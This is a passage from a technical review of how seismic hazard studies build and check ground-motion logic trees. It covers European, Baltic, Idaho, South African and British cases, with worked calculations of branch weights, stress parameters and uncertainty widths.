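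They suggest weights of 0.452 for the centre and 0.274 for each outer branch, proportional to the height of the normal curve at those points. With these weights, the tree's standard deviation is only 0.74 times that of the suite it summarises. Keeping the full spread would require outer branches at 1.35 standard deviations. Even then, the tree would be no wider than the spread of four models that share an archive of recordings. Rearranging a suite into one centre and two bounds makes its width easier to see, but justifying a wider tree requires evidence from outside the suite.

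### Twenty-seven branches for Europe

Douglas looked for that evidence in the differences between regions. He started from work on small earthquakes caused by projects such as geothermal wells. Nobody knows what stress parameter these earthquakes will have before a project begins, so Douglas and colleagues proposed starting with 36 models that covered the plausible range and changing their weights once recordings became available. Edwards and Douglas later tried this with data from the Cooper Basin, an Australian geothermal site whose data had not been used to build the models, and found that it worked.

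Douglas used a 2016 model by Kotha and colleagues as the backbone for natural earthquakes in Europe and the Middle East. His logic tree has three levels, with three branches at each split, so it contains 27 models.

The branches for anelastic attenuation are three versions of the backbone, fitted for Italy, Turkey and the rest of the region. Each has a weight of one third. The branches for stress multiply the whole prediction by one of these factors, with the natural logarithm in brackets:

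| Stress branch | Weight | Peak acceleration | Spectral acceleration at 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.185 | 0.6 (−0.5) | 0.7 (−0.4) |
| Middle | 0.63 | 1.2 (+0.2) | 1.1 (+0.1) |
| Upper | 0.185 | 2.5 (+0.9) | 1.8 (+0.6) |

The remaining branches represent statistical error. Douglas took their values from Al Atik and Youngs's estimates for the NGA-West2 models and placed the outer branches at the 95 percent confidence limits. He swapped the normal-faulting and reverse-faulting values because the European backbone has better data for normal-faulting earthquakes.

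To choose the stress factors, Douglas began with the average differences between the backbone and recordings from Italy, Turkey and Greece. He calculated their uncertainty with a method that allows for the correlation between recordings of the same earthquake. He then added comparisons between the backbone and five regional models, for Turkey, Italy, Greece, Iran, and central and eastern North America. He included the North American model to represent a stable continent, since parts of northern Europe might resemble one. The averages scatter around a level somewhat above the backbone, so the middle branch has a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.

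The weighted mean of the logarithms for peak acceleration is 0.2, and each outer branch lies 0.7 from it. The stress branches therefore have a standard deviation of

√(0.185 × 0.7² + 0.185 × 0.7²) = 0.43

Adding a statistical error of 0.1 to the 0.43 from the stress branches gives only √(0.43² + 0.1²) = 0.44. Douglas reports a total of about 0.45 at short distances, so nearly all of the uncertainty close to an earthquake comes from the stress branches. At a period of 1 second, the same calculation gives 0.32 but he reports 0.39, so the attenuation versions or the statistical branches must add more at that period. The total reaches 0.66 by 300 km because the three attenuation versions of the backbone diverge with distance.

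Douglas is somewhat reassured that the width near the source is similar to the values he inferred from site studies, although those values are uncertain.

The tree depends on several extrapolations. Douglas derived the stress factors from earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 6 at 20 to 60 km and applied them to all magnitudes and distances. Earlier simulations partly support this, because they showed that changing the stress parameter has little effect on how shaking grows with magnitude. There are too few recordings within 10 km to measure regional differences. Douglas also assumed that three versions of the backbone adequately sample the attenuation rates of a whole continent, though he says this is probably untrue. The tree also ignores differences in crustal structure, although waves reflected from the base of the crust can strongly influence shaking beyond about 50 km.

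Errors at long distances have a limited effect on hazard maps. In a study that Douglas cites, the average earthquake contributing to the peak-acceleration hazard had a magnitude of 5.0 and a distance of 19 km for Cardiff, and a magnitude of 5.2 and a distance of 25 km for Oban, in western Scotland. Where the contributing earthquakes are this close, the estimated hazard depends mainly on the stress branches.

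### What local recordings can remove

Douglas intended the full tree for countries without recordings. Where recordings exist, the analyst changes the weights of the nine combinations of attenuation and stress, using the same log-likelihood score as in the European suite. Douglas did this for Georgia and Iran, which have limited data, and for Italy, which has a lot.

At short distances, the Italian recordings reduced σμ only from about 0.45 to 0.41. In Toro's approximation with k = 3, mean shaking then exceeds median shaking by 29 percent instead of 35 percent. σμ fell more at greater distances, where the recordings could distinguish between the attenuation versions. Douglas attributes the small change near the source to the large uncertainty in the average stress effect, which remains even with many recordings.

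The scoring rule probably contributed too. Suppose the middle stress branch is exactly right and the aleatory scatter is 0.7, the same as the distance to each outer branch. Each outer branch then receives exp(−0.5), or 61 percent, of the support that the middle one receives. If the analyst multiplies the outer branches' starting weights by this figure, the standard deviation of the stress branches falls from 0.43 to 0.36. More recordings would not reduce it further, because the score is an average per recording.

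The averaged score limits how far the weights can move, so Douglas's figure of 0.41 for Italy is poor evidence that so much remains unknown even with a large archive. Bayes' rule would move the weights too far, as it would have done for the European suite. Douglas lists the updating procedure among the parts of his method that need more work.

It is also unclear how finely to divide the map. Douglas gave each country its own weights for convenience, although geology does not follow borders. Recordings from Molise and Umbria-Marche, both in central Italy, differ considerably. The two areas may need separate models, or the difference may only reflect the one or two earthquake sequences recorded in each.

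### The 2020 European tree

The 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model adopted Douglas's framework in place of the 2013 suite. In *Innovations in Ground Motion Characterisation for the 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model*, Weatherill, Kotha and colleagues (2020) object that a suite makes the estimated uncertainty about a region's earthquakes depend on which models happen to be available. This uncertainty can even be smallest where there is least information. The 2013 logic tree had four to six models for active regions but only two for the old, stable crust around the Baltic.

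The new backbone came from 16,344 recordings of 786 earthquakes, with magnitudes from 3.1 to 7.6. For shallow earthquakes it has the form

ln Y = e₁ + f(M) + [c₁ + c₂(M − 4.5)] ln √((R² + h²)/(30² + h²)) + [(c₃ + δc)/100] × [√(R² + h²) − √(30² + h²)] + δL + scatter

where Y is the shaking, M the magnitude, R the distance to the surface projection of the rupture in kilometres, and h an effective depth. The function f(M) describes growth with magnitude:

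f(M) = b₁(M − 6.2) + b₂(M − 6.2)² up to magnitude 6.2

f(M) = b₃(M − 6.2) above it

The term with c₁ and c₂ describes how waves weaken as they spread out. The term with c₃ adds the remaining decay with distance, which is mostly anelastic attenuation. The scatter contains the aleatory differences between earthquakes, between sites, and between individual recordings.

The regional correction δc adjusts how fast shaking decays around the recording station, and δL adjusts how strong the shaking is for earthquakes from a particular source region. The regression treats each as a random effect, so it estimates the individual regional corrections together with their standard deviation across regions. The team used two existing geological maps to define the regions. The data included enough stations to estimate δc in 45 of 111 attenuation regions and enough earthquakes to estimate δL in 54 of 119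 source regions.

The standard deviations of these corrections, τc and τL, determine how far the branches spread. Each correction has branches at −1.732τ, 0 and +1.732τ, with weights of 0.167, 0.666 and 0.167, which together give the same standard deviation as the full normal distribution. Combining the corrections gives nine branches with the following weights.

| | Weaker source | Average source | Stronger source |
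|---|---|---|---|
| Faster attenuation | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| Average attenuation | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Slower attenuation | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.028 |

At short periods τL is roughly 0.4 to 0.5, close to the width of Douglas's tree near the source. If τL is 0.45, the stronger source branch predicts about 2.2 times the central shaking and the weaker one slightly less than half of it.

The attenuation branches all coincide at 30 km because their term in the equation is zero there, whatever the value of c₃. If the effective depth is 8 km, a branch with c₃ 0.5 higher than another, which means slower decay, predicts 41 percent stronger shaking at 100 km but 9 percent weaker shaking at 10 km. The source branches prevent pinching at 30 km by keeping σμ at τL.

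Douglas's framework also had branches for statistical error. Weatherill and colleagues removed them because the backbone's statistical error partly overlaps with the differences between regions. For the source branches, they used the larger of τL and the statistical error instead of adding the two. This makes little difference where data are plentiful. If τL is 0.4 and the statistical error is 0.1, treating them as independent would give 0.41, and taking the larger gives 0.40. For very large earthquakes at short distances, where recordings are sparsest, the statistical error can be as big as τL. If both were 0.4, treating them as independent would give 0.57, so taking the larger could remove nearly a third of the width, though it is hard to say how much of that would have been double counting.

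The default tree is for regions with few or no recordings. For well-recorded parts of southern Europe, the team grouped similar attenuation regions into five clusters and gave each cluster its own central value and spread for c₃. Shaking fades quickly with distance in western Italy, around Corinth and in the southern Aegean, where the crust is hot and deforms rapidly. It fades slowly in the Pyrenees and much of central and eastern Europe.

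The team did not do the same for sources, because most source regions had too few earthquakes to estimate δL reliably. The whole continent therefore keeps the full τL, and uncertainty close to an earthquake is about the same in central Italy as in Britain, even though Italy has a far better record. This choice is cautious for Italy but may not be for Britain.

### Active regions as a proxy for quiet ones

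The 2020 tree treats a region without recordings as a new draw from the population of recorded regions. This is statistically sound if the regions belong to one population, because τL is then the likely size of the unknown correction. But most of Europe's strong-motion recordings come from the Mediterranean, where earthquakes are frequent, and the tree applies their spread to places where earthquakes are rare.

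The difference between the backbone and the true median in a quiet region can be written as A + r, where A is any difference between quiet regions in general and active ones, and r is ordinary variation from region to region, with standard deviation τL. We can estimate this ordinary variation by comparing active regions with each other, but not A, which is absent from those comparisons just as an error shared by every model in a published suite is absent from the differences between the models.

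As an illustration, if τL is 0.45 and A has a standard deviation of 0.40, the total uncertainty for the quiet region is 0.60. With k = 1.5, a typical value for a quiet area, the mean shaking exceeds the median by 31 percent instead of 16 percent. More recordings from Italy and Greece would improve the estimate of τL but would provide no information about A.

Douglas acknowledges that his tree's range could be too narrow for stable areas, although his calibration includes one North American model and so allows for some of the difference. Atkinson and Adams's lower limit prevents a quiet region from appearing better understood than an active one, but it does not measure A either.

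Weatherill and Cotton looked for seismically quiet regions where A might be large. Northern Europe has hardly any strong-motion recordings, so they compared how well the crust and upper mantle transmit seismic waves, how fast shear waves travel at depth, how much heat flows to the surface, how thick the crust is and how old the bedrock is. All of these change across a line from Denmark to the Black Sea. The crust is typically 30 to 40 km thick west of the line and 45 to 55 km thick east of it. The northeastern side is a craton, a piece of very old and stable continental crust, and its properties resemble those of central and eastern North America.

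This comparison produced the most direct evidence that the default tree can be too narrow. The NGA-East models for North America predict stronger short-period shaking than even the upper branches of the default European tree. If they describe the Baltic region correctly, the true median there lies outside the default tree's range. A Finnish model, which adjusts one of the NGA-East models with local recordings, gives values towards the upper end of the North American range.

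Neither comparison is conclusive. The Finnish recordings come mostly from earthquakes below magnitude 3.5, and the Finnish model also relies on American data. Weatherill and Cotton used American amplification models to convert the NGA-East predictions from very hard rock to ordinary rock. The US review panel found a similar combination too strong at short periods, so some of the gap between the American models and the European tree may be an error in the American predictions. At longer periods the two sets have a similar centre and range.

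### A separate tree for the Baltic craton

For the craton, Weatherill and Cotton built another backbone from 21 equally weighted North American models. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of the predicted medians at each magnitude, distance and period. They then fitted the European backbone's equation, without its regional corrections, to these values. The uncertainty in the new logic tree is the spread of the models around the fitted curve, which does not vary with magnitude or distance. It is 0.47 for peak acceleration and ranges from 0.39 at a period of 0.25 seconds to 0.56 at 10 seconds.

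This part of the tree has 80 percent of the weight. Its three levels of shaking, at −1.732, 0 and +1.732 standard deviations, combine with three levels of amplification between hard and ordinary rock to make nine branches. The other 20 percent goes to four branches of the default tree, in case the craton resembles the rest of Europe. These branches combine average or stronger sources with average or slower attenuation. Weatherill and Cotton thought it implausible that shaking in an old, cold crust would be systematically weaker or fade faster than the European average, so they dropped the branches that predict this. The stronger source and the slower attenuation each have two thirds of the weight in their pair.

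To choose the 80 percent share, Weatherill and Cotton scored all 13 branches against a few recordings of earthquakes with magnitudes of only 3.0 to 4.1, made at hard-rock sites in Finland and neighbouring countries. They considered these data inadequate for calibrating a model but good enough to inform the split between the two groups. Raising the craton model's share from 50 to 95 percent changes the calculated shaking at a period of 0.1 seconds by a factor of about 1.5.

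In a test for a site on the southern coast of Finland, the nine-branch approximation of the craton model gave almost the same mean hazard as the much larger American tree, but a notably lower 16th percentile. A simple backbone can therefore reproduce the mean hazard from a more elaborate tree. The agreement is little evidence that the width is right, because both trees derive from the same NGA-East models.

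The conversion to ordinary rock had a larger effect than replacing the 2013 models. On very hard rock, the old and new European trees agreed closely at an annual frequency of 1 in 475. After conversion to ordinary rock, they differed by a factor of two at short periods and an annual frequency of 1 in 2,475. The 2013 team had assumed that the softer upper layers damp the fastest vibrations, whereas in the new amplification model these layers strengthen them. This assumption is visible in the uncertainty branches for amplification, but the width of those branches was set largely by expert judgement.

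The craton tree shares a weakness with published suites. Weatherill and Cotton assume that the 21 models are an unbiased sample of the uncertainty about shaking in central and eastern North America. Ten teams developed most of these models within one project, and the value of 0.47 would not reflect an error common to those teams. The craton has its own backbone because the differences among active European regions might not cover the shaking there, but the range of that backbone's branches comes from the differences among the North American models.

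Weatherill and Cotton kept the default logic tree for much of northern and western Europe because they judged the crust there similar enough to that of the Mediterranean. They based this judgment on the same geophysical maps used to separate the craton. Those maps are a reasonable guide to attenuation, which depends directly on the rock that the waves cross. They are weaker evidence about the stress parameter of earthquakes not yet recorded, and that parameter accounts for most of the uncertainty close to the source.

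## One central model adjusted to a single site

The default European tree gives a wide range of predictions close to an earthquake because an unrecorded region could have almost any stress parameter within the European range. A team studying one site can often narrow the predictions if nearby instruments have recorded even small earthquakes, because it can then estimate the local stress parameter and attenuation and adjust the backbone to match. Boore and colleagues did this for the Idaho National Laboratory, a nuclear research site in the western United States.

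### Adaptability and applicability

Analysts used to choose models by how well they seemed to suit the target region. *Criteria for Selecting and Adjusting Ground-Motion Models for Specific Target Regions* follows this practice and states that a study must use more than one model to capture epistemic uncertainty.

Bommer and Stafford (2020), in *Selecting ground-motion models for site-specific PSHA*, argue that outside the few regions with abundant recordings, analysts will rarely find a model that fits the source and path properties of the target. A model's general-purpose site term is at least as unlikely to match the ground under a particular site. Because any model will probably need adjustment, Bommer and Stafford recommend choosing one that is easy to adjust correctly, even if another looks closer to the target before adjustment.

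A simple way to adjust the model would be to shift it by its average difference from local recordings. Bommer and Stafford doubt this is reliable unless the recordings come from earthquakes of many magnitudes. In the standard theory of earthquake sources, halving the stress parameter weakens the shaking at 0.5 cycles per second by more than a third in a magnitude 7 earthquake, but by only about 1 percent in a magnitude 4 earthquake. An average difference measured on small earthquakes could therefore be badly wrong for large ones.

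They prefer to estimate each physical difference between host and target and change the corresponding part of the equation. A model suits this method if each source and path property has its own term, if the host region's properties are well known, and if shaking grows with magnitude as theory predicts. For shallow earthquakes, they judged the 2014 model by Chiou and Youngs the most adaptable. In simplified form it is

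ln Y = F_C + F_SoF + F_S + F_GS + F_A + other terms

F_C is a constant for each vibration period, F_SoF depends on the style of faulting, and F_S describes how ground motion grows with magnitude. F_GS describes how waves weaken as they spread out, and F_A = γR is anelastic attenuation, where R is the distance from the rupture and γ is a negative coefficient. The other terms, which cover details such as the depth and dip of the fault, stay as they are in the Idaho tree.

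### A hinge that moves with the stress parameter

The theory behind the magnitude term concerns the Fourier spectrum, which gives the strength of the ground motion at each frequency f. For a simple earthquake source it is

E(f) = C M₀ f² / [1 + (f/f_c)²], where f_c = ξ(Δσ/M₀)^(1/3)

M₀ is the seismic moment (a measure of the earthquake's size), Δσ is the stress parameter, and C and ξ are constants. The corner frequency f_c falls as earthquakes get larger.

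In a small earthquake, f_c is far above f and the spectrum is close to C M₀ f², which doesn't depend on the stress parameter. In a large earthquake, f_c is far below f and the spectrum is close to C M₀ f_c², which is proportional to M₀^(1/3) Δσ^(2/3). On a graph of log amplitude against magnitude, these two approximations are straight lines, and the one for large earthquakes is shallower. The lines meet at the hinge magnitude, where f_c equals f.

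Seismic moment grows tenfold with every two thirds of a magnitude unit. Changing the stress parameter from Δσ_H in the host region to Δσ_T in the target region therefore moves the hinge by

(2/3) log₁₀(Δσ_T/Δσ_H)

The Chiou and Youngs magnitude term consists of two nearly straight lines that meet at a hinge, so an analyst can adjust the model for a new stress parameter by moving the hinge. A quadratic curve might fit the same recordings about as well, but an analyst couldn't adjust it this way because it has no hinge.

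### The host region's properties

The adjustment uses differences between the properties of the host and target, so it needs estimates for both. Analysts have commonly taken the host's properties from seismological studies of the region where the recordings were made. Chiou and Youngs used recordings from several parts of the world, and no single region's properties describe them all.

Boore and colleagues instead use properties inferred from the model itself. Al Atik and Abrahamson had already derived a profile of shear-wave speed with depth in rock that is consistent with the model's predictions. They paired it with a value of kappa, which measures how strongly the ground beneath a site damps high-frequency shaking. Keeping the profile and kappa fixed, Stafford and colleagues simulated earthquakes and searched for the stress parameter and attenuation that best reproduced the model's predictions.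 They found a stress parameter that rises with magnitude up to magnitude 5 and then stays constant at about 99 bars (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure).

The standard deviation of that estimate is 0.031 in natural-log units, or about 3 percent. It is this small because Stafford and colleagues fitted their simulations to a smooth equation rather than to scattered recordings. It measures how precisely the simulations can reproduce the equation, and gives little indication of how well anyone knows the stress parameters of the earthquakes behind it. The adjustment uses only the ratio of the two stress parameters, so if the simulation method overestimates both by the same factor, the error cancels.

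### The target region's properties

For Idaho, the team used recordings from several seismic networks in and around the laboratory. It first removed the estimated effect of the ground under each instrument. Seven stations at the laboratory had measured velocity profiles, and the team used a Sammon's map to help match every other station to the most similar of the seven.

A weak recording at a distant station might mean a weak source, rapid attenuation along the path or strong damping under the instrument. To separate these effects, the team worked in three stages:

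1. It estimated the stress parameter of each earthquake, the regional attenuation and the kappa of each site together.
2. It kept the kappa values and estimated the stress parameters and attenuation again.
3. It kept both the kappa values and the attenuation, and estimated only the stress parameters.

The stress parameter varied widely between earthquakes. This variation is aleatory and belongs in σ, while the logic tree should represent the uncertainty in the regional average. To estimate that uncertainty, the team generated 4,000 artificial sets of stress parameters from the measured values and their errors, and fitted a line to each set. Each line was flat above magnitude 5, like the host estimate. Combining the results gave a median of 86 bars with a standard deviation of 0.233.

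Most of the recordings came from earthquakes below magnitude 5 and more than 100 km away, whereas most of the hazard at the laboratory, except at long periods, comes from earthquakes above magnitude 5 within 100 km. The flat line above magnitude 5 is therefore largely an assumption carried over from the host model. If the true stress parameter in Idaho were 30 percent higher at magnitude 6.5 than the flat line implies, median shaking at a period of 0.1 seconds would be about a fifth stronger than the source adjustment allows for on every branch of the tree.

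### Turning differences into branches

Response spectra, which engineers use to describe the peak response of simple structures, grow more slowly with magnitude than Fourier spectra do. Boore and colleagues therefore multiply the shift in the hinge by a correction factor that depends on the vibration period. At 0.1 seconds, the factor is 2.65 if the target has the lower stress parameter and 2.84 if it has the higher one. For an earthquake well above the hinge, the change in ln Y at this period is 0.90 times the corrected shift.

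The median stress parameters, 86 bars in Idaho and 99 in the host, move the hinge by −0.110 after correction. Shaking from large earthquakes falls by about 9 percent. The team represented the uncertainty with five pairs of values:

| Host stress parameter (bars) | Target stress parameter (bars) | Change in shaking at 0.1 seconds (%) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 56 | −30 | 0.101 |
| 97 | 71 | −19 | 0.244 |
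| 99 | 86 | −9 | 0.309 |
| 102 | 104 | +1 | 0.244 |
| 105 | 131 | +18 | 0.101 |

For a normal distribution, five branches with these weights lie at the mean and at 0.801 and 1.813 standard deviations on either side of it. They preserve 99 percent of the distribution's standard deviation.

For attenuation, the team drew 1,000 random sets of values for the host and the target, allowing for the errors in the estimates and their correlations. It simulated shaking in both regions with each set and calculated

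Δγ = ln(Y_T/Y_H)/R

where Y_T and Y_H are the shaking in the target and the host. It averaged Δγ between 30 and 100 km, and added the result to γ in the model. At a period of 0.1 seconds and magnitude 6.5, the middle value is −0.0065 per kilometre, which weakens the shaking by 12 percent at 20 km and 48 percent at 100 km.

The five attenuation branches give very similar results. At 20 km they reduce the shaking by 11.5 to 13 percent, so the adjustment shifts the centre of the tree but adds almost nothing to its width. This is partly because Boore and colleagues left the spreading term, F_GS, unchanged. Different combinations of spreading and attenuation produce similar shaking at the distances that matter to engineers, and the recordings were not enough to tell them apart. All the branches therefore use the host model's spreading term and share any error in it.

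### The ground under the site

The central model needs a separate adjustment for the rock under the site. Seismic waves travel faster through harder rock and are amplified less, which by itself would make shaking weaker at every frequency. But hard rock often also has a low kappa, which means that it removes less of the high-frequency motion. The two effects can work in opposite directions, so the adjustment has to include both.

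Earlier projects usually made this adjustment in two steps, from the model's rock to a layer deep below the site and from there to the surface. The Idaho team calculated the hazard for the host model's reference rock and then made a single adjustment, using the ratio of the amplification in the site's complete profile to that in the host's. To apply it, the analyst multiplies the annual frequency of each level of rock shaking by the chance that the local ground amplifies it above the level of interest, then sums the products. This step introduces the uncertainty in the amplification, in addition to the uncertainty in the ground-motion tree.

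A measured profile matters because general-purpose amplification factors are crude. *Site-specific PSHA*, a case study at the Euroseistest site in Greece, cites the European building code, which gives all sites in a class the same amplification factors even though soil response can change with the strength of the shaking.

Modelling one site in detail also allows a smaller σ, because the σ of a published model includes differences between recording sites. Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues, in *Application of Single-Station Sigma and Site-Response Characterization in a Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Analysis*, stress how much even a small reduction in σ affects the rare shaking that matters for nuclear plants. If site differences contributed 0.30 to the total σ of 0.57 in Baker's single-fault example, subtracting their variance would leave a σ of 0.48 and halve the rate of exceeding 1 g.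 The reduction is justified only if the analyst includes the remaining uncertainty about the site's amplification in the logic tree.

### A tree with 150 branches

The Idaho tree also has two nodes for features of the Chiou and Youngs model that are not specific to Idaho. One covers the correction that Chiou and Youngs made at long periods and three other NGA-West2 teams did not. The other covers normal faulting, the main type in the stretching crust around the laboratory, for which the model had data from only eight earthquakes.

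| Node | Options | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Long-period correction | Keep it, or undo it | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Weaker shaking in normal faulting | None, half or all of the model's reduction | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Stress parameter | Five values | 0.101, 0.244, 0.309, 0.244, 0.101 |
| Anelastic attenuation | Five values | 0.101, 0.244, 0.309, 0.244, 0.101 |

The options combine into 2 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 150 paths. The weights are examples rather than recommendations. Most published models predict weaker shaking from normal faulting than from strike-slip faulting, so Boore and colleagues gave less weight to the option of no reduction.

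Some nodes have no effect in some calculations. For a magnitude 6.5 earthquake at 20 km, undoing the long-period correction doubles the shaking at a period of 10 seconds and raises it by a quarter at 5 seconds, but changes nothing below 2 seconds. At those short periods, the 150 paths therefore give only 75 different medians.

Take a normal-faulting earthquake of magnitude 6.5 at 20 km, and suppose that the original model predicts 0.40 g at a period of 0.1 seconds for a strike-slip earthquake of the same size. Suppose also that it makes normal-faulting shaking 0.8 times as strong, which is the ratio found for peak acceleration in Greece. One path then runs as follows:

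| Choice | Weight | Multiplies the shaking by | Median so far (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the long-period correction | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Apply half of the normal-faulting reduction | 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Use the highest stress parameters | 0.101 | 1.18 | 0.42 |
| Use the middle attenuation value | 0.309 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The weight of this path is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.101 × 0.309, or 0.006. The heaviest paths have a weight of 0.019 each and the lightest 0.001. Across the tree, the median ranges from 0.20 to 0.42 g.

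The centre of the tree is 0.28 g, while the original model would have predicted 0.32 g for this normal-faulting earthquake. Adding equal branches above and below the original, as the USGS does, would have left the centre at 0.32 g.

For this earthquake, the stress branches have a standard deviation of 0.14, the normal-faulting branches 0.08 and the attenuation branches less than 0.01, which gives a total σμ of 0.16. In Douglas's European tree, the stress branches alone had a standard deviation of 0.43. A region with its own recordings should have a narrower tree than an unrecorded one. But the width of 0.16 depends on the assumption that the average from small, distant earthquakes holds for large, close ones. It also leaves out the uncertainty in site amplification and in the host model.

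### The host model's own error

The median of the Chiou and Youngs model still has statistical error after the model is adjusted to Idaho. The Idaho study therefore added a fifth node for this error, using the values that Al Atik and Youngs estimated for the NGA-West2 models.

Al Atik and Youngs give larger values for normal faulting than for other styles. Boore and colleagues suggest using the smaller values even in Idaho, because the logic tree already has a node for the shortage of normal-faulting data and using the larger values would count that shortage twice.

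Three branches at the fifth node would increase the number of paths to 450. A statistical error of 0.1, typical of a model with plenty of data, would raise σμ in the example from 0.16 to 0.19.

### Later changes to the procedure

The laboratory completed its hazard study in 2022, and in 2023 Boore published an addendum with two corrections to the method. Neither changes the hazard calculated for Idaho.

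One concerns the pairs of stress parameters in the five source branches. The original procedure combined the lowest host value with the lowest target value, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. This treats the errors in the two estimates as perfectly correlated, although one estimate came from the host model's predictions and the other from recordings around Idaho. If ξ_H and ξ_T are the standard deviations of the logarithms of the host and target stress parameters, the standard deviation of the difference is

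ξ_T − ξ_H with perfect correlation

√(ξ_T² + ξ_H²) with no correlation

In Idaho, where ξ_T is 0.233 and ξ_H is 0.031, these formulas give 0.202 and 0.235. If ξ_H were 0.10, they would give 0.133 and 0.254, and the original procedure would make the source branches about half as wide as they should be. If the two standard deviations were equal, the original procedure would make all five branches coincide, and the tree would include no uncertainty about the source. Boore thinks the estimates will be uncorrelated in most applications, if not all.

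The other correction lets the attenuation adjustment vary with distance. A structure with a period of 0.1 seconds responds to a range of frequencies whose proportions change as the waves travel, so a constant adjustment is too strong at long distances. The error is less than about 5 percent within 100 km, but at 300 km and a period of 0.1 seconds, the corrected shaking is twice as strong as with a constant adjustment. This would matter at a site threatened mainly by large, distant earthquakes.

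According to Boore, analysts around the world have used or are using the corrected method in high-level hazard studies. The addendum identifies only the Idaho project, so there is little public evidence of how well the method works at other sites.

### Thyspunt

An earlier site study in South Africa combined published models with scaling. *A SSHAC Level 3 Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Hanson, Scherbaum and colleagues, 2015) describes the study, which was for a possible nuclear plant at Thyspunt, on the coast. South Africa has low to moderate seismicity. The study was the first outside North America to follow the SSHAC Level 3 process. The Council for Geoscience carried it out with specialists from Europe and the United States, according to the South African Government's *Safety assurance through Seismic Hazard Assessment at the Thyspunt Site*.

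The Thyspunt team took several published models, adjusted them to the site's bedrock using local estimates of kappa, and scaled them to cover more of the uncertainty. For example, a tree of this kind with three starting models and four scale factors would have 12 branches.

Keeping several models preserves their different rates of decay with distance and growth with magnitude, whereas the Idaho branches all have the same spreading term. But scaled versions of different models can overlap, as the added USGS branches do. Different paths through the Idaho tree can also lead to similar shaking, but the options at each node are different values of one physical property, such as a stress parameter of 71 or 86 bars. An analyst with new recordings can change the weights on those values without reconsidering the rest of the tree.

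### Where the method can be used

Boore and colleagues conclude that weighting published models by how well they might apply to the target region would now be "difficult to justify" in site studies, and they say analysts are rapidly abandoning the practice. Their case is strongest where local recordings exist, because the analyst can then correct the centre of the tree and trace each part of its width to a measured property. It is weaker on model form, because an analyst using a single backbone cannot tell how much the results depend on the equation its developers chose.

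Practice also remains mixed. The site model that Aldama Bustos and colleagues described in 2022 for a new nuclear plant in the United Kingdom still used several published equations, and they compared it with a backbone model.

Boore and colleagues concede that their method would be hard to apply over broad regions, or at sites with very few recordings. The stress parameter and attenuation may vary across a broad region, so a single average would be wrong for much of it. With very few recordings, the analyst must choose the range of stress parameters largely by judgement, and the source branches then become scale factors much like those in the European tree.

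Similar physical parameters can also be useful in a model for a whole country. *Ground motion models for earthquakes occurring in the United Kingdom* (2024) presents a tree of 162 branches for rupture depth, the spreading and attenuation of waves, damping at the site and the stress parameter. Unlike the Idaho tree, this tree includes uncertainty in the spreading term. The paper starts with weights from expert judgement and updates them by Bayes' rule. It also condenses the tree for engineers into a backbone with three or five branches, each at a stated percentile of the shaking.

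## Whether a backbone tree is centred and wide enough

Nobody can measure how much uncertainty a logic tree ought to contain. The true median for a given earthquake and site is a single number, and σμ describes how far from it the analyst should expect to be. If later recordings reveal the true median, they give the size of one error, which is a poor guide to the typical size. A true median 30 percent above the centre of the tree would be unsurprising whether σμ was 0.2 or 0.6. Douglas's test of a 1981 tree covered many magnitudes and distances, but only one suite of models and regions with plentiful recordings.

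### Five checks at a British nuclear site

Analysts therefore use indirect checks. In 2022, the team that modelled ground motion for Sizewell C, a new nuclear plant on the east coast of England, published five such checks, partly because its peer reviewers had asked about pinching. The Sizewell tree had 15 branches, made by adjusting each of five published models to the site's rock with three values of kappa, the measure of high-frequency damping. Local recordings were little help because they came mostly from earthquakes below magnitude 5.3 and more than 100 km away. Although the tree was a suite, the same checks work for a backbone.

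The team first plotted the percentiles of the predicted medians against distance and vibration period, for magnitudes from 4 to 7.5. The percentiles bunched together in places, for example at magnitude 5 and a period of 0.2 seconds, but the team judged the bunching too slight to justify rejecting the tree. Such plots can locate a narrow band, but they cannot show whether it is narrow because data are plentiful or because the models share an error. The plots also showed that the centre of the tree matched the site-adjusted Chiou and Youngs model out to about 80 km. This is weak evidence of good centring, because the same model supplies three of the 15 branches.

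The team then used Sammon's maps to compare all 11 models on its shortlist, including those it later rejected. Leaving out the rejected models could have hidden a gap that the selection had created. The 15 branches covered the area occupied by the whole shortlist without clustering, and the weighted centre lay towards the middle. However, the maps cannot show predictions that nobody has published, and the team acknowledged that the spread on the map most likely understates the full uncertainty.

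For the third check, the team compared σμ with its values in six other ground-motion models. It set the lower limit at about 0.2, based on the NGA-West2 models with Al Atik and Youngs's minimum addition. The team reasoned that shaking in Britain should be no better understood than shaking in the best-recorded regions. The upper limit, from NGA-East, was about 0.4, or 0.5 above magnitude 7. NGA-East covers a much larger and more varied region. In the Sizewell tree, σμ fell below 0.2 within 10 km of an earthquake at periods above 1 second. It also did so at periods near 0.5 seconds, for a small range of magnitudes and distances around magnitude 4.5 and 8 km.

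A high σμ can also be misleading. In the tree for Wylfa, another British nuclear site, it reached 0.5 to 1.0 at long periods. The Sizewell team thought the likely cause was unrealistic predictions from versions of one British model.

The team also built a backbone for comparison by multiplying the Chiou and Youngs predictions by the ratio of simulated shaking at Sizewell to simulated shaking in western North America. They used three stress parameters (50, 100 and 200 bars) and three values of kappa, which gave nine models. The 16th, 50th and 84th percentiles of these models generally agreed with those of the suite. However, the two trees are far from independent, because both use the Chiou and Youngs model and the same kappa values, and the simulations for Sizewell took their source and path properties from a British model that is also in the suite. The team advised against using this backbone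 to calculate hazard, because it covered uncertainty in only two inputs and relied on an approximate simulation of the host region.

Finally, the team applied Toro's formula in reverse to the finished hazard curves. The implied σμ was lowest at periods around 0.2 seconds but stayed above 0.2 at every period. At periods above 1 second it was about 0.3 or more, so the low values within 10 km had little effect on the hazard. These figures also include uncertainty about the earthquake sources, so a ground-motion tree that was too narrow could go unnoticed.

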